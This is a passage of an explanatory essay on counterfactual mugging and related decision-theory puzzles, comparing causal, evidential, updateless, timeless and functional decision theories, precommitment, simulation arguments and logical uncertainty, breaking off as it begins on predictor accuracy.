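# Counterfactual coin-flip bets and nested trust: when an agent can rely on another's prediction of its precommitment

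## What is the coin-flip bet, and where does trust enter it?

The coin-flip bet is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. A predictor flips a fair coin. If the agent loses, the predictor asks it for a small sum. If the agent wins, the predictor pays it a large sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. The puzzle is whether an agent that has just lost should pay. Most of the literature calls this problem counterfactual mugging, after Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The "mugging" is a stranger's demand for money, and it is "counterfactual" because the demand is based on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

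The counterpart offers the bet, and the bettor is the one who may have to pay. In Nesov's version, the counterpart is Omega, a stock character in such puzzles who has superhuman powers of prediction.

### The bet and what it is worth

Omega tells the bettor that it has just tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it is therefore asking for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the bettor $10,000, provided the bettor would have given up the $100 on tails. Other writers swap heads and tails, so it is easier to speak of the losing flip, after which the counterpart asks for money, and the winning flip, after which it may pay.

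Nesov adds several stipulations, each of which rules out an easy answer. Omega is completely honest about the coin and about what it would have done, so the bettor cannot refuse on the ground that the story is a swindle. Omega can also predict what the bettor would do if asked, even when it never asks. The bet requires this ability because Omega doesn't ask for the $100 after a winning flip and must rely on its prediction alone. The deal happens once and has no other effects, so paying earns neither a reputation nor better terms next time. The bettor also gets no warning, and first hears of the bet when told it has lost.

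In a postscript, Nesov asks the reader to assume that the coin is deterministic. If its fall depended on a quantum event, then on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it would land both ways, in different branches of reality, and a bettor might pay for the sake of a copy who really collects the $10,000. A deterministic coin lands the same way in practically every branch, so practically no copy collects the prize.

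One commenter under the post offered an everyday version of the bet. A lottery has two tickets left, one of them worth $10,000, and the seller calls while you are out. Your friend Bob buys one for you with his own $100, picks the wrong one, and asks for his money back. Most people would pay Bob. Other commenters objected that you have a long friendship with Bob to protect, and that nothing in the story suggests he would have kept a winning ticket from you if he had expected you not to repay him for a losing one. The coin-flip bet is harder because you have no friendship to protect and the predictor gives you the prize only if it expects that you would pay after losing.

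Now for the sums. Before the flip, someone who would pay faces an even chance of losing $100 and an even chance of gaining $10,000:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

Someone who would refuse gives nothing after a losing flip and gets nothing after a winning one, for a value of $0.

| | After a winning flip | After a losing flip | Value before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
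| Would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After a losing flip, only the middle column of figures still applies, and there paying is $100 worse than refusing. More generally, if the counterpart asks for *c* and offers a prize of *P*, paying is worth (*P* − *c*)/2 before the flip and −*c* after a losing one. The second value does not depend on *P*, so raising the prize from $10,000 to $1 billion makes no difference to a bettor who counts only from the present onward, but the prize is nearly all that matters to one who counts from before the flip. The two bettors agree on the facts and differ in the point from which they count.

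### Policies and precommitments

Each row of the table stands for a policy, which is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet, including those that never occur. The counterpart pays for the bettor's policy rather than for a single act. After a winning flip, the bettor does nothing, and it earns the $10,000 because of what its policy would have it do after a losing flip.

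If the value lies in the policy, the bettor would like to fix the policy before the coin flip, which is called precommitment. Nesov describes one way to do this, in which the bettor signs a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party for refusing Omega's request. After a losing flip, the bettor then chooses between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so even a bettor who looks only forward will pay Omega. The third party therefore never collects, and the bet keeps its full expected value of $4,950. Any penalty above $100 would have the same effect.

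The bettor gets no warning, so they cannot arrange a contract in advance. Only their own way of reasoning can stop them from keeping the $100, so any precommitment must be internal. An agent might have changed itself earlier into one that pays in such cases, or it might already reason this way. Such a commitment can be narrow. When a commenter worried about beings that reward people for refusing, the reply was that the commitment covers only the situation in the post, not every request for $100.

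### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The coin-flip bet descends from an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which Gary Drescher describes in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). A benefactor shows you two sealed boxes, a small transparent one containing $1,000 and a large opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A few minutes ago, the benefactor ran a detailed simulation of you and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the simulation showed you taking that box alone.

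Philosophers use the problem to distinguish two theories of choice. Causal decision theorists rank actions by what they would cause. They take both boxes to gain the extra $1,000, since taking only one cannot put money into a sealed box. Evidential decision theorists rank actions by how good the world probably is, given that the agent has taken them. They take one box because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there.

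Unlike in Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential decision theory agree in the coin-flip bet, and both recommend refusing to pay after a losing flip. Paying at that point causes nothing good. It may well be evidence that the counterpart would have predicted payment and rewarded it after a winning flip, but the bettor already knows that the flip was lost, so this evidence gives no reason to pay. To justify paying, the bettor needs a different rule. An updateless agent chooses the policy that was best before it learned the outcome and follows that policy afterwards. It still notices how the coin landed and may act differently in different circumstances, but it doesn't choose a new policy each time it learns something. The next section discusses whether a rational agent should reason this way.

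Precommitment is far less controversial than payment. Under either standard theory, an agent that knows about the bet before the flip and can bind itself should do so, because this raises its expected payoff by $4,950. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a bolder suggestion about Newcomb's problem, that we should all bind ourselves now to taking one box, without knowing whether we will ever face the choice. He notes that Spohn endorsed this idea in 2011. Applied to the coin-flip bet, it would have an agent commit to paying without advance notice of the particular flip.

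### Where the puzzle came from

The idea predates Nesov's post. A comment under the post points to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In von Korff's version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a beggar the penny had they met one instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions now, so as to maximize your current expected utility, and then stick to the plan. Under this rule, a selfish traveller gives the penny. Easwaran found this behaviour very odd, though he granted that it seems the best overall plan for someone who does not yet know whom they will meet. Von Korff's meetings recur daily, and he observed that generosity would spread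 if people could get food in no other way. Nesov's bet lacks that support for giving because it is a single encounter with none to follow.

Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) discusses a similar problem, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In a talk, Drescher describes a predictor that runs a simulation in which you see $1 million in the large box. It fills the real box if and only if the simulated you then leaves the $1,000 alone. Drescher thinks you should take only the large box even when you can see both sums of money, though he admits that this is too counterintuitive to argue for decisively in a short talk. As in the coin-flip bet, the predictor rewards people for what they would do in a situation that may never arise. Someone who would take both boxes never sees the $1 million, because the predictor leaves the large box empty.

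Unlike a person who leaves the $1,000 behind and receives the million, a bettor who pays after a losing flip loses $100 and gets nothing in return, because the reward is paid only if the coin lands the other way.

The same contrast holds for Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who is excellent at reading faces offers to take you to town if you will give him $100 on arrival. Once in town, you would have no selfish reason to pay. If you act only on selfish reasons, the driver can see that you would break your promise, so he leaves you behind. Someone who would pay gets the ride and is better off, even after paying the $100.

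Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (July 2009), told the hitchhiker story on the way to a list of problems he could not solve. Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and decision theory, included the coin-flip bet with larger stakes: the counterpart asks for $1,000 and offers $1 million. On those figures paying is worth $499,500 before the flip and costs $1,000 after a losing one. He first credited the problem to Drescher's book, then added a correction that Nesov had invented this formulation independently. (His correction also gives the transparent-box rule a little differently: the predictor has a 1% error rate and fills the box only for people who would take it alone whether it looked full or empty.)

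Yudkowsky had no doubt that the agent should pay. He argued that an agent expecting many such problems would rewrite itself into one that pays. But he lacked a general procedure that would yield this answer and explain how a decision made in one state of knowledge can depend on the probabilities the agent held in another. His confidence came partly from a view he had set out earlier, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, that rational agents should win, whatever style of reasoning that takes. Nesov, who lists the essay as related reading, ends his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

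### Two players who reason alike

So far only one side has had a decision to make. The standard model for decisions by two sides is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without communicating. With the payoffs in Drescher's talk, each gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player $1 more whatever the other does, so two players who follow that reasoning both defect and get $1 each.

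Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other prisoner is the player's clone. Confessing still dominates, and mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. But a clone presumably thinks as the player does, and Drescher bases his case for cooperation on a similar likeness. If both players are good enough to find the correct answer to the problem, they will find the same one, just as two people who can add will get the same total. Each can then cooperate, expecting the other to do so too.

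The argument requires both players to be competent and their competence to be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is competent, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. According to Easwaran, two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma should apparently also both cooperate if it is common knowledge that both follow Von Korff's rule. Ordinary people have more limited rationality, and Drescher conceded that he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of such players.

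### What the bettor has to trust

Nesov stipulates what a real bettor would have to find out. Some of his readers noticed this at once. When a commenter posted Omega's offer in the first person and asked everyone for $100, one reply said only "I don't believe you," and another pointed out that he had given no reason to believe him.

The bettor must first trust that the counterpart predicts well. If the counterpart awarded the $10,000 by a second coin toss, bettors who refuse to pay would collect it as often as those who pay, and the $100 would be a loss. But a single play never tests the prediction. After a winning flip, the counterpart acts on its prediction but never asks for the $100, so nobody sees whether it was right. After a losing flip, everyone sees the bettor's answer, but no payment depends on the prediction.

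The bettor must also trust that the counterpart would have paid the $10,000. That depends on the counterpart's honesty and ability to pay, not its skill at prediction. A superb predictor might never have intended to pay, or might not have flipped a coin. After being told the flip was lost, the bettor cannot tell an honest offer from a fraud, because both consist of an account of the bet and a request for $100.

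The list can stop there for Omega, which follows a fixed rule and bases its payment only on what it predicts the bettor would do. Omega loses an average of $4,950 to every bettor who would pay, but it needs no motive for offering the bet. A counterpart with interests of its own would want something in return for that loss.

In a two-sided bet, either party may have to pay. A coin picks one of two people, Ann or Ben, who can then do the other a favour that costs the giver $100 and is worth $10,000 to the receiver. If both would do the favour, each stands to gain $4,950 on average. Suppose the coin picks Ann. On the reasoning that favours paying Omega, she has a reason to pay if Ben, had the coin picked him, would have paid because he predicted that she would pay. If he would have paid or refused regardless of what he predicted, her willingness to pay gains her nothing. So Ann must trust that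 Ben relies on her as she relies on him, and Ben, by the same reasoning, must trust the same of her. To predict Ben, she has to predict his prediction of her, which is partly a prediction of what she predicts about him. Yudkowsky also put this kind of regress on his list of unsolved problems.

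## Why pay once the flip is lost?

In Nesov's version of the bet, the counterpart never lies and never predicts wrongly. The bettor has lost the flip, has promised nothing and will never deal with the counterpart again. Nobody disputes that paying was worth $4,950 before the flip and is worth −$100 now. Anyone who thinks the bettor should pay has to explain why a bettor who knows the second figure should act on the first. People have offered several explanations, some of which work only for certain bettors.

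### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that an agent expecting many such bets would rewrite itself to pay when it loses. Suppose it expects a hundred of them at his stakes of $1,000 and $1 million. A payer can expect to lose about fifty flips, paying about $50,000, and to collect about $50 million on the rest. A refuser neither pays nor collects anything. An agent that foresees this will want to be a payer, whichever decision theory it starts from.

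Nesov stipulates that there is only one bet, which removes the premise that more will follow. Becoming a payer after losing that bet costs the agent $100, with no later bet in which to earn it back. The argument from many bets is a good reason to become a payer early, but it gives an agent who didn't do so no reason to pay after losing.

An agent might close this gap with a commitment broad enough to cover bets it has never heard of. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), a LessWrong post on why someone might act as an updateless agent would, describes such a commitment. The agent can't list every problem it will meet, so it resolves to act in each one as it would have committed to act if it had known of the problem when it made the resolution. The post calls the result "Son of X", where X is the theory the agent held at that moment. Such an agent pays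 Nesov's counterpart even though it didn't foresee the bet. But if the counterpart turns up before the agent has made the resolution, the agent was "born into" the bet, and this argument gives it no reason to pay.

The decision theory an agent started with still matters after the agent has given it up. Suppose the counterpart predicts the agent's behavior on Monday, the agent resolves to pay on Tuesday, and the counterpart asks for the money on Wednesday. A former causal decision theorist refuses, because Tuesday's resolution can't have caused Monday's prediction. A former evidential decision theorist may still pay, because the resolution is evidence of what the counterpart predicted. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, plays down this difference for humans, arguing that nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to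 matter.

That post also gives up a claim that most defenders of paying want to keep. On its account, paying after a losing flip may well be irrational as a choice, and the bettor pays out of something like loyalty to a past self who made the general commitment. Decision theory then covers which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" covers how an agent should bind its future self to irrational ones. I.e., one can be right to have become a payer and still be acting irrationally when one hands over the $100. (The post offers this as a more palatable way to describe the view, and its own author thinks the original description is closer to the truth.)

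MacAskill, a philosopher, has proposed that causal decision theorists rank dispositions and rules, as well as acts, by their effects. The commitment post argues that ranking dispositions this way cannot replace a commitment when the coin is deterministic and the bet is unforeseen. By the time the bettor thinks about the bet, it knows that the coin landed against it and could not have landed otherwise, so neither the act of paying nor a disposition to pay has any good effects.

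Academic philosophers discuss a related idea called resoluteness, which means sticking to a plan that conflicts with one's present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys the arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some rely on the claim that it is rational not to reopen a settled question, so they don't fit Nesov's bettor, who never settled anything. Others defend an act because it follows from a beneficial way of deliberating, even if it goes against the agent's preferences at the time. A bettor with no earlier plan can use this second kind of argument, provided it already deliberates in the beneficial way.

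### Choosing without the news of the flip

The best-known theory under which an agent pays Nesov's counterpart without any earlier promise is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai, a computer scientist, published it on LessWrong in August 2009 as *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a month after Yudkowsky had listed the bet among his unsolved problems. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes it as something like a guess at the timeless decision theory that Yudkowsky had announced but not yet written up. Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating, and took credit only for making it easier to understand.

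An ordinary expected-utility maximizer takes two steps. It first revises its probabilities in the light of what it has observed, and then chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*w* | *o*) × U(*w*, *a*),

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, *o* is the observation and U is the payoff. For the bettor, the observation is the counterpart's request. Given the request, a winning flip has probability 0 and a losing flip has probability 1, so paying is worth 0 × $10,000 + 1 × (−$100) = −$100.

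An updateless agent ranks policies instead. It chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, π),

and then does whatever π prescribes for the observation it has made. The bar and the *o* have gone from the probability, and this is the step at which the theory declines to use the news of the flip. Both outcomes keep their probability of one half, so paying is still worth $4,950. The request matters only at the end, when the bettor looks up what its policy prescribes on receiving one. The bettor has no false beliefs about the coin. It would bet at any odds that the flip was lost, and it still gives the winning flip half the weight when it compares policies.

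Dai's first version compared acts for one observation at a time, while later versions compare whole policies. Both give the same result here because the counterpart asks for payment after only one of the two outcomes. Their results can differ when an agent has to coordinate its acts across different observations.

The formula yields the answer Yudkowsky wanted but doesn't justify it, because someone who doubts that a lost chance should count will doubt any rule that counts it. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* observes that acting updatelessly means, more or less by definition, doing something that looks bad from one's current perspective.

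A card game in *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, makes the rule look less arbitrary. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants *p* as small as possible. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high. He does best to state the probability *q* that he really believes, because his expected loss, *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², is smallest at *p* = *q*. They play once. Bob is in another room and can't read Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

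Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, Bob will conclude that she holds a high one whenever she doesn't show her card, and he will say 1, which costs her a dollar. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each time.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
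|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

With the low card in her hand, Alice is in the bettor's position. She can give up 25 cents for the sake of a game in which she drew the other card, or she can keep the money and be a player who can't keep her card secret. The case only requires Bob to reason well about her, with no strange offer from anyone and no prize from him.

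I find it easier to sympathize with Alice than with the bettor, but this may be because people who keep secrets usually expect more questions. If you refuse to answer even when the answer would clear you, a later refusal won't reveal that you have something to hide. Alice plays only once, so this reason doesn't apply to her. An updateless agent still hides the low card, while an agent that considers only the card it holds shows it.

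### A bettor who may be the simulation

The counterpart has to predict what the bettor would do, and one way is to simulate the bettor losing the flip. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated bettor has the same evidence as the real one and can't tell which of the two it is. A bettor who has just heard the request to pay should then assign some probability to being the simulated one.

Let *q* be that probability, and take Yudkowsky's stakes. If the bettor is the simulation, paying costs no real money and earns the real bettor $1,000,000. If the bettor is real, paying costs $1,000. So paying is better when

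*q* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × $1,000,

which simplifies to 1,001 × *q* > 1, or *q* > 1/1001. A bettor who thinks there is even a 0.1% chance of being the simulation should pay. At Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000 the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes a similar point about Drescher's transparent boxes: a chance to multiply the final payoff by 1,000 outweighs even a small probability of being the simulation, and the post puts the actual probability above one half.

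A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because a simulated payment causes the counterpart to hand over the prize. It also works for a bettor who has never committed to anything. But it depends on facts about the counterpart that Nesov left open. The counterpart may predict without running anything that could wonder whether it is in a simulation, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* adds that a coarse, low-compute simulation might not give the same answer as the agent it stands for. The simulated bettor also has to care about the real one's money. In the post's example, an agent wants paperclips, and the counterpart tests that agent's reasoning on a simulated agent that wants staplers. The stapler agent gains nothing by earning paperclips for someone else, so a causal decision theorist in its place would refuse to pay. The argument also conflicts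 with the stipulation that the counterpart is honest. The simulated bettor is told that it lost a flip that the real bettor won, so anyone who takes the argument seriously has to suspect that the counterpart's announcement may be false.

A different objection concerns the counting. Suppose the counterpart asks for $101, offers only $100, and runs two simulations after a winning flip. Three bettors could then be hearing the request, two simulated and one real. If the bettor thinks it equally likely to be any of them, paying is worth

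2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33,

and the argument tells it to pay. But before the flip, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50. A bettor who reasons this way loses 50 cents a play on average, and will keep on losing for as long as the counterpart keeps asking.

One reply is that neither simulation earns the prize alone, since the counterpart wants to see both pay. If each gets credit for half of it, paying is worth 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −$0.33, and the bettor refuses. With *n* simulations, a prize of *P* and a request for *c*, paying is then worth (*P* − *c*)/(*n* + 1). However many simulations there are, the bettor should pay whenever *P* is greater than *c*, which is exactly the condition for the policy to be worth having before the flip. The repair works, but an evidential decision theorist needs a further reason to adopt it, because the two simulations decide alike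 and each one's payment is therefore evidence that the real bettor will get the whole $100.

### When the counterpart asks after either outcome

In another variant, neither outcome counts as losing. The counterpart asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the bettor would have paid had it landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after either | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
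| Refuse after either | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |

Someone who always pays ends with $9,900 and someone who always refuses ends with nothing, however the coin falls. This is a much stronger result than a better average, because the refuser can't defend refusing by pointing to how the coin actually landed. Proponents of the case add that they can think of no situation in which the refuser is certain to do better.

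I don't think the verdict carries over to the original bet, at least not directly. After a losing flip there, the refuser has $0 and the payer has −$100, so the refuser is better off in the outcome that happened. One can defend paying only by weighing that outcome against the one in which the agent wins the flip, and whether to do so is the matter in dispute.

An evidential decision theorist can also treat the two bets differently on principle. In the symmetric version, paying after heads is evidence that one would have paid after tails, and the counterpart is about to hand over $10,000 on exactly that condition. If paying after heads raises the probability that one would have paid after tails by *r*, it is worth *r* × $10,000 − $100, which is positive once *r* is above 1%. The prize is still to come, so this theorist pays without any updateless reasoning. In the original bet the same evidence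 concerns a prize that the bettor already knows it has missed. (One might doubt how closely the two choices are linked, since the bettor sees heads in one case and tails in the other. A link of just over 1% isn't much to ask, though.)

The symmetric version does rule out the view that a rational agent should never let an outcome that didn't happen affect what it does. An agent that followed this view would end up with $9,900 less than one that pays, whichever way the coin landed. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested a simpler game that shows the same thing, in which you play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the version of yourself that saw the other side of the coin. One respondent thought an updateless agent would obviously cooperate. The respondent also said that a timeless agent would defect, but then withdrew that claim.

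One attempt to bring the original bet closer to the symmetric one adds a side bet on the coin at even odds. If a payer bets $5,050 before the flip that they will lose it, they end up with $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950 after a win and $5,050 − $100 = $4,950 after a loss. A refuser with no side bet gets nothing in either case. If the refuser does place a side bet, the payer can add the same one to the $5,050 and still finish $4,950 ahead of the refuser either way. But a bettor can place the side bet only if they know about the original bet before the flip, and then they could also have signed a contract to pay. Nesov's bettor can do neither.

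### The case for refusing

Someone who refuses to pay can accept all of these figures. The bettor already knows that paying will lose $100 and refusing will change nothing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each of its options pays should take the one that pays most. This is about as modest a requirement as a theory of choice could have, and paying violates it.

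The refuser also accepts that a bettor who refuses would have missed the $10,000 after a winning flip, but considers this irrelevant because the flip was lost.

The bettor didn't know about the bet beforehand and made no commitment to pay, even if, as a defender of paying may say, it would have committed had it known. In Newcomb's problem, people who act as though they had committed to taking one box usually find the million there, so they do well to act that way. After a losing flip, however, the bettor does better to act as though it had made no commitment, since it then keeps the $100 and learns that it had indeed made none. Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win therefore seems to favour refusing to pay.

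Even an actual plan to pay might not bind the bettor after the flip. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that rationality requires an agent to stay consistent with its earlier plans, and appeals to what the philosopher Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality. On this view, an agent at different times is not a single decision-maker, so the bettor after the flip need not do what the bettor before the flip would have wanted. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) similarly argues that an agent should choose the best act available to it, given its current beliefs. Binding itself is one such act, and an agent that gets the chance should take it. An agent that never got the chance has no reason to decide as though the coin had not yet been flipped, because the world in which the coin fell the other way does not exist.

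The post tests this position on a case that looks bad for it, a pair of bets that the philosopher Rachael Briggs devised for the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once after heads and twice after tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. With one choice of stakes, she can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and another at each awakening that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her. Suppose that when she wakes, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads because it produces twice as many awakenings. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she also expects to make the same choice at every awakening, so the second bet looks worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, and she takes it. Over both bets, she loses $2 after heads ($17 − $19) and $2 after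 tails (−$14 + $12).

A certain loss usually counts as a sign of irrationality. The post replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't commit, she should act on what she believes when she wakes, and the fact that the pair looked like a sure loss on Sunday gives her no reason to turn down a bet that looks good now. The post compares this to the coin-flip bet, where an agent able to commit should pay and an agent born into the bet should not. This position is consistent, but it means accepting that two individually sensible choices can add up to a loss the agent could have foreseen.

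Perhaps the deepest reason to refuse concerns what the bettor values. An agent might care about outcomes only while, as far as it knows, they remain possible for it. It would then care about both outcomes before the flip and only one afterwards, which seems consistent. An agent could instead care about what happens in worlds that might have been, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* lists this as a motivation for paying. This concern can give even a bettor born into the bet a reason to pay, provided that the bettor gives enough credence to there being a world where the coin fell the other way. But a bettor who lacks the concern has made no obvious mistake, and the argument gives them no further reason to pay.

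Defenders of paying answer that the refuser assumes what needs proof. The refuser compares the two policies only by their results after a losing flip, which assumes that only the actual outcome counts. The refuser can fairly make the same objection to the defenders. They argue that paying does better on average, but that average includes the winning flip that didn't happen, and whether that outcome matters is the point in dispute.

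The defender can break the tie by pointing out that nobody reading about this bet has just lost a flip. We are deciding in advance how to reason, while both outcomes are still open to us, so the better way of reasoning is the one that pays after a lost flip. A theory of choice is flawed if we would want to override it whenever we could see a decision coming. I think this is the best argument for paying. It is a strong reason to become an agent that pays in future bets, and refusers mostly accept that much. But they ask about a bettor who never had these thoughts and is asked for $100 today. The defender can tell that bettor only that a better reasoner would pay.

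The size of the loss also matters. Suppose the bettor stands to lose a hand instead of $100, and to gain their life instead of $10,000. An even chance of survival is worth risking a hand, but many people who would hand over $100 after losing the flip would refuse to give up the hand. A case that MacAskill calls Bomb goes further. In the version given in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, you must take one of two boxes. The right one will cover your living room in glitter. The left one is empty if a predictor foresaw that you would take it even on seeing a bomb there, and otherwise holds a live bomb. You look and see the bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, so a policy of taking the left box almost always spares you some hours of cleaning and almost never kills you. If you would accept that trade in advance, the updateless choice is to take the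 left box and burn to death. Schwarz called such advice insane. Someone who pays the $100 because the policy was best beforehand needs either to accept this too or to explain why the principle stops applying somewhere between the two cases.

A bettor who can't decide whether the value before the flip counts or only the present does might still hedge. If it gives probability *p* to the first view and the rest to the second, paying comes out ahead when *p* × $4,950 > (1 − *p*) × $100, that is, when *p* is above about 2%. This is sensible advice for somebody who really meets the counterpart, if dollars can be compared across the two views, but it doesn't show which view is right.

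### What the theories advise

Causal and evidential decision theory both advise an agent to bind itself before the flip if its counterpart has not yet made a prediction. If the counterpart has already made its prediction, a causal decision theorist sees no gain in a binding promise, which would only cost it $50 on average. An evidential decision theorist still binds itself.

| Theory | Advice before the flip | Advice after a losing flip, with no commitment |
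|---|---|---|
| Causal | Bind yourself to pay, if the prediction is still to come | Refuse, unless you may be the simulation |
| Evidential | Bind yourself to pay | Refuse, unless you may be the simulation |
| Timeless | Become a payer | Disputed |
| Functional | Adopt the policy of paying | Pay, on the usual reading |
| Updateless | Adopt the policy of paying | Pay, if the winning flip still has enough weight |

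The entry for timeless decision theory reflects a disagreement about whether the theory pays. In reply to the LessWrong question *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, people said that the theory is underspecified, that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay, and that others doubted this. One respondent reported a consensus that the bet was a pretty good argument for preferring the updateless theory.

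An agent following functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. MacAskill describes the theory as differing from causal decision theory only over correlations that depend on that output. The counterpart's prediction is correlated in this way because the counterpart has to work out the same procedure's answer. But an agent could reason this way and still not pay, if it gave the winning flip no weight once it knew the result. Most people say that an agent following the theory would pay, assuming that it also chooses its policy from an earlier standpoint.

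### Which earlier standpoint should fix the policy?

Nesov's bettor heard the rules and the result together, so it never knew the rules without also knowing the result. An updateless bettor has to reason as if it knew the rules but not the result.

The answer can change if the bettor also sets aside its knowledge of which being it has met. Suppose the other possibility is a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the counterpart and nothing to anyone who would pay. If the two beings are equally probable, a payer can expect 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.25 × $100 = $2,475, and a refuser can expect 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. Refusing is then the best policy from this standpoint, even after the counterpart has appeared and the bettor knows that the rival isn't there. Refusing comes out ahead whenever the rival is more than 0.495 times as probable as the counterpart.

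Defenders reply that the rival should start with a far lower probability. A full description of the rival has to include a description of the counterpart, and on a common way of assigning prior probabilities, each extra bit of description halves the probability, so a hundred extra bits would make the rival's probability negligible. Defenders also reply that one could add a rival to any puzzle to reward any choice, so puzzles are useful only if we leave such beings out. This seems fair as a rule for discussing thought experiments, but it doesn't help an agent that has to act on its real prior. An updateless agent's choices depend on that prior much more than a causal or evidential agent's do, because it can never drop a possibility for having turned out false.

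Paying is harder to justify when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. The counterpart picks the trillionth digit of π, which neither party has worked out. If the digit is even, it will ask for $100, and if it is odd, it will pay $10,000 to a bettor who would have paid. They compute the digit, and it is even. Before that, the bettor gave even and odd equal probability, so the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. One can at least picture a coin landing the other way, but the digit was always even, so the bettor could win the $10,000 only in a world where arithmetic comes out differently. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls it nonsensical to care for its own sake about what happens in a world that couldn't exist.

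The post allows one exception. There may really be worlds where a counterpart offered the reverse bet on the same digit, promising the prize if it was even. A bettor who pays in this world is then linked to one who collects in that world, and the link doesn't require an impossible world. But this helps only if the counterpart might have chosen either side.

Paying is easier to justify for a bettor that made a general commitment earlier, because the commitment was made at a definite time. If the bettor bound itself on Monday and computed the digit on Tuesday, it still gave each answer an even chance on Monday, so it should pay. If it computed the digit on Sunday, Monday's commitment doesn't cover the payment, because by then the policy of paying was worth −$100. The post concludes that such a commitment is relatively unproblematic, but that it can't justify ignoring anything the agent already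 knew when it made the commitment. It also expresses doubt that there is any compelling justification for ignoring mathematical facts the agent has known from the start.

A comment under the post tries to justify paying by imagining three agents. The first knows that the hundredth digit of π is odd, the second is hypothetical and knows that it is even, and the third doesn't know. The first has no reason to bargain with the second, who can't exist. But the third takes both of them seriously, and the first may take the third seriously, so all three could settle on a common policy. This shows how the bettor can take an impossible outcome into account, but it doesn't explain why an agent that knows the digit should defer to one that doesn't.

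Hardly anyone would pay on the first digit of π. Everyone who has heard of π knows that it is 3, so at no point in their adult lives would a bet on its being even have looked attractive. An artificial agent's starting point depends on its builder. A builder who doesn't know the trillionth digit has reason to build an agent that pays, but one who has looked it up and found it even would only be giving away $100 by doing so.

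## How accurate must the prediction be?

Nesov's counterpart never predicts wrongly. A more ordinary one would sometimes reward people who would have refused to pay and deny the prize to people who would have paid. Even if it is honest about the coin and the prize, paying stops being the better policy once its error rate is high enough.

### The threshold

Let *C* be the sum the counterpart asks for and *R* the prize. Let *a* be the chance that the counterpart predicts payment when the bettor would pay, and *b* the chance that it predicts payment when the bettor would refuse. A perfect predictor has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

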